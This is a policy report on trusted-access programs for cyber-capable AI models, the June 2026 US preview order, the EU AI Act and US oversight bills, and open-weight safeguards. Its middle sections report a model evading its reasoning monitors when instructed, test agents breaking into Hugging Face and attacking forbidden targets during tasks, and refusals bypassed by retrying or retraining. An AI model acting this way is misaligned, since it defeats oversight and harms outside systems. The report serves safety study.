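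When Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week later, Anthropic lifted only the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. It planned a separate program for a few researchers from life science organizations, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A company that Anthropic trusts to look for software flaws therefore gets no extra help with pathogens. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, the public model, so the price did not exclude anyone who could afford Fable 5.

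Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, under which its Opus and Sonnet models blocked vetted defenders less often. In October it rebuilt the program with three tiers, and the new version includes Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, users who have not applied may still be interrupted by the classifiers when analyzing malware or checking whether an exploit works.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter that one applicant received in September, gives the terms. The approval covers one account organization and only the uses the applicant described. Anthropic monitors the activity and can narrow or revoke the permission if the activity goes beyond those uses. Ransomware, large-scale data theft and the servers attackers use to control hacked machines stay off limits even to approved users.

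### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's scheme for cybersecurity, Daybreak, grew out of a pilot that the company expanded in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for work that imitates an attacker, such as penetration testing. The table shows the rules as of late November.

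| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application | Individuals and organizations | Businesses only |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

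In one of OpenAI's examples, users in two tiers asked for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the Red user, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused the Blue user. A thief could use the same program to take over someone's accounts, so the decision to answer depends almost entirely on who is asking.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and have a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy. For organizations, a company called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then runs its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red customers must log in through their employer's system. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved network addresses.

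These measures make it harder to steal or borrow an account, the closest equivalent to having a friend blow into an interlock. They cannot stop an approved user from passing a finished exploit to someone else.

Anthropic says it requires everyone in its program to let it keep their data, except organizations with an exemption. It also logs each time a person looks at stored traffic from its Mythos-class models. OpenAI instead treats data retention and Daybreak approval as separate decisions. Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep generally have to set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

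### How access ends

Both companies can end access much faster than a state can punish an interlock user. An individual loses access to Daybreak if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a valid key. Even after fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success.

Applicants who fail verification can sometimes try again, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply under the current requirements. OpenAI may have let in people it should have rejected, or it may have had to recheck legitimate users, and its short explanation does not make clear which.

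OpenAI has a reason to keep its checks secret, since a fraudulent applicant could use a detailed explanation of a rejection to do better next time. But a wrongly rejected researcher cannot correct an error without knowing what it was. OpenAI could let an independent reviewer see the evidence and reconsider the decision without disclosing the checks to the applicant.

### The June 2 order and GPT-5.6 Sol

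The US government became involved in deciding who gets early access. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary preview of "covered models". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, a developer gives the government a model before any other partner gets it, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

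OpenAI had to work with the government before that framework existed. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The release came on June 26, two weeks after the export order that took Fable 5 offline. OpenAI argues in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. It accepted the limit because it saw this as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

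On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without clear authority from Congress. A company can refuse in theory, but OpenAI received its request just after the Commerce Department had shown, with Fable 5, that it could make a company withdraw a model within hours. The think tank also worries that a president could use secret criteria to favor allies. For example, an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted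 partner before an election and leave out the other party's.

The government's formal answer is that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The practical argument for an early look is that government testers may know about threats that a developer does not, and agencies can start fixing their own systems before attackers get the model. Twelve days is a short wait if the preview prevented even one serious attack, but no published evidence shows that it did.

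Companies may also cooperate without any threat. RUSI points out that being a trusted partner of the US government can help a developer win contracts. This incentive makes participation more voluntary than the critics suggest, but it also gives developers a reason to let officials influence their releases.

The preview differs from a true conditional permission because there is no default ban, so a company could release a covered model without a preview and not break the order. But a license would otherwise protect the company better, because a licensing law would normally set a public standard, require reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal to a court. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the government had much of a licensing agency's influence without those duties. It also lacked an agency's clear power to stop a developer, so if the developer had refused to cooperate, it would have had to improvise again,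 as it did with export controls.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. EU law also shows that regulators can have early access under published rules, since it lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models.

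### How OpenAI released its "Critical" models

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a web file.

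OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent would still have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI also applied the reverse of trusted access by making Astra more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk.

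The first testers with full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them (Fortune, 2026). On September 3 it released the model to a limited set of Daybreak organizations, with paying subscribers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Those customers got the standard safeguards.

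OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions without being told to.

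Defenders did not get early access to the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users and developers on the same day, November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Only Red customers can get it with fewer refusals.

Two weeks later, UK AISI published tests of both models on its hardest simulated company network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and a technical problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. UK AISI turned the safeguards off for these tests. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

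An ordinary subscriber therefore could not expect the same help. The tests indicate what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak or a stolen Red account, although Red accounts still have some safeguards. The tests also make the release schedule look odd, because the public had to wait for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, while any paying customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra on its first day. Better safeguards may justify that difference, but that argument relies heavily on OpenAI's own tests of those safeguards.

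### Who gets in

Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A developer that can admit only a few organizations has good reason to start with large infrastructure companies and the makers of widely used software, because approving one of them can protect millions of people. But these are often the organizations that already have the best security teams.

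Independent researchers can get Daybreak Blue but cannot apply for Red. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access to individual researchers through Blue. But according to OpenAI's later help page, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so an approved researcher faces the same restrictions on Astra as any other subscriber and has to use a weaker model for requests that Astra refuses. OpenAI is working on changing this.

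Small companies face additional problems. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that most requests to Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, which replied that it was still working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first. This is one case, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates.

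OpenAI's rules can also be awkward for security consultants. They allow an approved user to test someone else's system with explicit permission, but exclude "externally offered security services" and direct companies that offer them to a partner program. A small business without security staff may therefore depend on whether the consultant it hires is a partner.

US organizations have had an advantage in getting access. After the June suspension, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some foreign institutions have also been given or offered access. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos Preview, and Claw Times reports that OpenAI offered EU institutions a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and people there cannot qualify whatever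 their record. RUSI expects this dependence on US decisions to push other governments toward building their own models or relying on open-weight ones.

A price cut would help less here than in Washington's interlock program, because approval does not depend on ability to pay. It could still matter for poorly funded defenders once they qualify. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to initiatives that include subsidized access and training for organizations such as water utilities and local governments. OpenAI and Anthropic are also putting their models into existing security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes this as a way to reach the teams that defend hospitals and utilities. A hospital could then benefit without going through the full vetting itself.

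Approval rates by country and size of organization would show how much these efforts help, but they would need to be adjusted for the quality of applications. A low rate for small firms could mean either that the checks are unfair or that more of those firms are unsuitable.

### What defenders found

Those admitted have benefited greatly. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Mozilla used Mythos to help find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser, according to Claw Times, citing Engadget. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber helped find three critical flaws in a popular database, as well as more than 400 flaws in the core of an operating system, which could give an intruder greater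 control of a machine.

In an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber, researchers found another 81 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them. Some of the 81 may have been in code written after the spring, but the result suggests that one sweep with a powerful model does not find everything. A defender who gets each new model months late could keep missing flaws that attackers with the latest model can find.

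A count of flaws does not measure how many attacks the programs prevented. Attackers might never have found most of the flaws, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The Firefox figures are more convincing than a developer's total because Mozilla judged the flaws important enough to repair.

The harm from being excluded depends on the software. Firefox users get the repairs whether or not they have access to Mythos, so a few well-chosen partners can protect many outsiders. A hospital with custom-built software doesn't benefit unless someone examines that software. The case for wider access is therefore strongest for organizations with unusual systems and for small open-source projects that a large partner is unlikely to check.

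### When the trusted user is not the problem

Vetting is meant to keep out people with bad intentions, but a model can also do harm while working for an honest user. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI's staff were about as trusted as any users could be. After later testing, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

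OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard task and surrounds it with easy but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In a version of the test for GPT-6 Cyber, the model went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor, according to Riley. OpenAI observed no violations when it added its deployment safety instructions.

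At a rate of 0.07 percent, a customer who started 10,000 such tasks without those instructions could expect about seven violations. Real tasks rarely offer such easy targets, so the usual rate should be lower, but checking the customer's identity doesn't reduce it. Developers can reduce it by training models to stay within their permission and by keeping monitoring on when they lift the other safeguards.

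## The EU AI Act and US bills: market access after an assessment of safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whom to approve for trusted access and which safeguards to keep. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts such conditions into law. A company may sell a high-risk AI system in the EU only after an assessment finds that the system meets the Act's requirements. Those rules do not apply yet, but a narrower one took effect on December 2, 2026. It bans systems that can produce fake nude images of real people, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. In the United States, the main bill before Congress would have outside evaluators assess the largest developers' safeguards.

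### What a high-risk system needs before sale

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI that performs a safety function in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and border control. The rules cover anyone who sells such a system in the EU, wherever the company is based (scope article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

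The maker has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, and write technical documentation. The system must keep automatic logs and let a person oversee and stop it. It must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The maker also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. These requirements are much vaguer than the federal interlock specifications, and the Act leaves the details to technical standards.

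For most of the listed uses, the maker does the conformity assessment itself by checking its own procedures and documentation against the law. The exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose makers may assess themselves only if they have followed official standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an outside organization approved by a national authority. AI in regulated products goes through whatever assessment the product already needs, and a manufacturer doesn't need an outside body just because the product contains AI.

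The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. On a hiring tool, the mark means only that the maker has assessed its own product, though a buyer may mistake it for official approval. American states, by contrast, generally require a laboratory's test results before they accept an interlock.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a system can keep learning after sale within limits set in advance.

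After the sale, the maker must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A national authority can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds this power over most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it finds a violation, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the June order against Fable 5.

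### Later deadlines and older systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect and moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and without them companies would have had to prove compliance without an agreed way to do so.

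The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay leaves people unprotected for longer. It also calls the transfer of industrial machinery to separate rules a "dangerous carve-out". The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028, and if it does so on time, the gap should be small.

The delay matters more because the Act exempts older systems. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling more units without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the system safer. Few developers of large models could do this for long, but a company selling a simple tool for sorting job applications might do it for years.

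### The ban on nudification systems

The new ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had not proposed this ban. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations.

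The adopted text forbids a company to put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to produce the forbidden material. It also forbids this if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. The ban does not cover a general image generator with effective preventive measures.

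Filters do not make it legal to sell an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A company could still sell a system for making intimate images of consenting adults, but its safeguards would have to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The preamble to the European Union regulation lists measures that could count as safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, so a weak filter would fail even if nobody had built a better one. The company also has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards. But the text sets no maximum failure rate, and "sufficiently reduce" seems more lenient than the article itself,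 which requires safeguards that reliably prevent the material.

An acceptable failure rate would be hard to choose. Suppose a filter has a 99 percent chance of blocking each attempt, independent of the others. Someone who tries 100 different wordings would still have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one image. A useful standard would specify how much persistent effort the safeguards must withstand, and testers would have to use the methods that users share with each other.

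Nobody certifies these safeguards before sale, so the company first judges whether they are adequate, and an authority may disagree later. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so for at least the ban's first weeks, companies must comply without final guidance on which safeguards are adequate.

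The ban also applies to businesses and others who use a system professionally, but only if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A business that jailbreaks a well-protected image generator for that purpose breaks the law even if the generator's maker has complied. Authorities can therefore punish that business and leave the system available to others. The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a private individual who does the same thing can be punished only under other laws, such as criminal law.

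The largest obstacle is that people who want these images can use a site that ignores EU law. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Not all 50 appeared in an image. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight, all women. Another 22 had pages in their name with links to nudification tools beside their biography or portrait.

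Most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU, where a fine is hard to collect. Shultz and colleagues want authorities to also act against the pages that link to the tools. They published their audit in October, before the ban applied, so repeating it in a year or two could show whether these pages have become rarer.

Enforcement through app stores and search engines looks more promising, because many users find nudification tools there. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. A company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine, but it would lose many users if Apple and Google removed its app.

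### The main US bill

The FRONTIER Act is the closest US equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules, though it covers only the most advanced models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

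The bill would create independent verification organizations, private evaluators that need a federal license. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an under secretary in the Commerce Department would license and oversee them. The bill tracker PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold at $50 million for developers in general and $5 billion for "very large" ones.

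Developers at the two levels face different checks. Policy Gradients, in a defense of the bill, explains that a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor would also certify that large developers follow their own plans. The audit alone is a much weaker check, because a company can fully comply with an inadequate plan.

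A developer would not need approval for each model before release, but BillTrack50 reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the orders could also cover models that a company uses only internally. The essay's title suggests a practical weakness, since an agency with few staff could not supervise the verifiers well or judge an emergency quickly.

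### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department.

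Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department could not then block the model without petitioning a federal court and making its own detailed case. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

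| | EU rules for high-risk systems | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Usually the maker; an outside body for some systems | Verification organizations for very large developers, auditors for large ones | Outside evaluators |
| Are evaluators licensed? | National authorities approve outside bodies | Verification organizations need a federal license | No, they register and certify themselves |
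| Who may block a system | National authorities or the AI Office | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what proof | A breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The two American proposals set nearly the same threshold for harm, though Anthropic's covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and requires the developer to challenge the order, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government has persuaded a judge.

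Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 explains why it would want a court involved. A judge would have asked for evidence in June, and if weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic later found, the government could hardly have shown an imminent catastrophe. But courts respond poorly to fast-moving dangers. A better compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model for perhaps a week, unless a court reviewed the evidence and extended the order.

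The draft would also override some state AI laws and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Critics therefore argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", and the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

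Cimino added that the draft left out some ideas because they were too new to turn into legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He gave the example of proposals for slowing AI development in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz objected that a draft bill shows what its author would accept as a starting point.

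Amodei's November 2026 outline, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is stricter than the leaked draft. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. No customer depends on a model at that stage, so blocking it is less disruptive, but the government would have to predict how dangerous the model would become, which is harder to prove than what a finished model can do. How much power the government would gain therefore depends on the standard of proof in any bill based on the outline.

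### Who chooses the evaluator

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic's rule that payment may not depend on the result would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Interlock vendors face similar pressure where offenders can choose among them.

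A license helps because it gives the evaluator something to lose. Fathom, an organization that advocates for licensed verifiers and so has an interest in the bill, stresses that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. The bill also has conflict-of-interest rules. But verifiers would still compete for clients, and very few AI developers have $5 billion in revenue, so a verifier that lost one of them could lose much of its income.

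An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests a stronger remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one in which auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. An AI developer's safety plan is harder to judge than smoke is to measure, so spot checks would be less likely to catch a dishonest AI evaluator, which makes the choice of evaluator even more important.

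The EU has adopted part of this remedy. A maker that needs an outside assessment can normally choose its own notified body. For systems under the AI Office, however, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and assigns a notified body to do it on the Commission's behalf. The maker still pays, but cannot replace a strict assessor with a lenient one. Congress could do the same by letting the Commerce Department assign licensed verifiers to developers.

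Assigning evaluators works only if there are enough good ones. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office monitor the verifiers' capacity, according to PolicyRisk. To try to avoid a shortage, the EU has let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also check the AI in them, provided they apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. These bodies know the products but may have little experience with AI.

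### What compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying conformity could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The study behind the assessment, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), estimated about €29,000, or 17 percent of the system's cost, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

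A company without a quality management system would pay far more. The CEPS study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year.

Critics used these numbers in their own estimates. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated the total cost at €31 billion over five years. He calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. CEPS researchers replied that the 17 percent figure applies only to high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

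CEPS has the better argument about the total cost, since most AI systems are not high-risk. Mueller's small-business example is harder to dismiss. His €400,000 is close to the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year, and a start-up may well not have such a system already. All these estimates predate the final law. EU lawmakers acknowledged in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected, but gave no new figure there.

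### Whether certification favors large firms

These costs favor large firms because much of the work is the same however much a company sells. CEPS's figures imply that a new quality management system would cost a company with €1 million in turnover 26 to 40 percent of that turnover in the first year, but would cost a company with €100 million less than half a percent. A large company can also use the same system for 20 products.

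Certification favors companies that are used to regulation, as well as large ones. A small maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, because device law requires one, and the AI Act lets it add the new procedures to that system. A much larger software company entering the same market might have to build everything from scratch.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can scale the duties to risk and size. The AI Act does this first by leaving most AI systems outside the high-risk rules. For the rest, it offers smaller companies several kinds of relief:

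- Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.
- They can set up a quality management system in proportion to their size. Those without partner or linked companies can also meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way.
- Notified bodies must reduce their fees for small companies.
- Small companies get free access to regulatory sandboxes, in which they develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it.

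The Omnibus extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small category. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal alert, all the EU institutions involved supported the extension.

There is little evidence yet on whether companies use the relief. EU countries have until August 2, 2027 to open their sandboxes, and until the high-risk rules apply, few companies have a reason to seek a cheaper assessment. Many drivers eligible for Washington's interlock subsidy probably never received it, so it isn't safe to assume that companies will use the relief. The EU could check by publishing the number of assessments by company size, and the time and cost of each.

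The EU AI Act lets small companies write shorter documents, but they must still do the testing. It requires the same level of protection from small and large companies because a small company's hiring tool can reject as many qualified applicants as a large company's.

Scaling penalties to company size can create new problems. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine under the nudification ban is the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A small company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million. If it grew into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million, its maximum fine would rise to €35 million. The lower maximum also reduces the potential penalty for many of the companies most likely to break the ban, since most of the harm comes from small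 sites.

The FRONTIER Act goes further and exempts smaller developers from independent verification. Industry critics had already objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill's $5 billion revenue threshold would leave start-ups with little burden, and today the most capable models come from very large companies. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory could build a powerful model before it had sold anything and would then escape independent verification. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a laboratory, though someone would have to test the model first to know whether the rule applied.

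## Open-weight models: safeguards the developer no longer controls

Anthropic could repair Fable 5's classifier because every request went through its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control, much as a state does when an interlock is removed from a car. Any remaining protection has to come from a change in the driver or, for AI, in the model itself. Most of the benefit of interlocks disappeared once they were removed.

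### What publication takes away

The published weights don't include the classifiers that the developer runs alongside the model. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can run the model without it. Monitoring and account bans also fail, because the developer never sees the requests.

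A developer also cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. An order like the one against Fable 5 might stop new downloads of an open-weight model from the main sites, but people could keep using and sharing the copies they had.

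Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so this safeguard stays with the published model, but it is easy to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Sometimes retraining isn't necessary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

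### Blocking an ability or preventing it

A classifier resembles an interlock because it blocks a harmful result without changing the underlying ability. Treatment for drinking tries to change the person, and among Florida's repeat offenders it was associated with fewer offenses after the interlock was removed. The closest AI equivalent to treatment is "unlearning", in which the developer tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

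Unlearning has mostly failed to last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The methods probably fail because they suppress knowledge without erasing it, so a little retraining brings it back. Researchers have therefore turned to preventing the model from learning the material at all.

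### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

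To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

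The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the unlearning but had no effect on the filtering. Many honest users retrain open-weight models for their own purposes and could accidentally remove a safeguard that unrelated text can undo.

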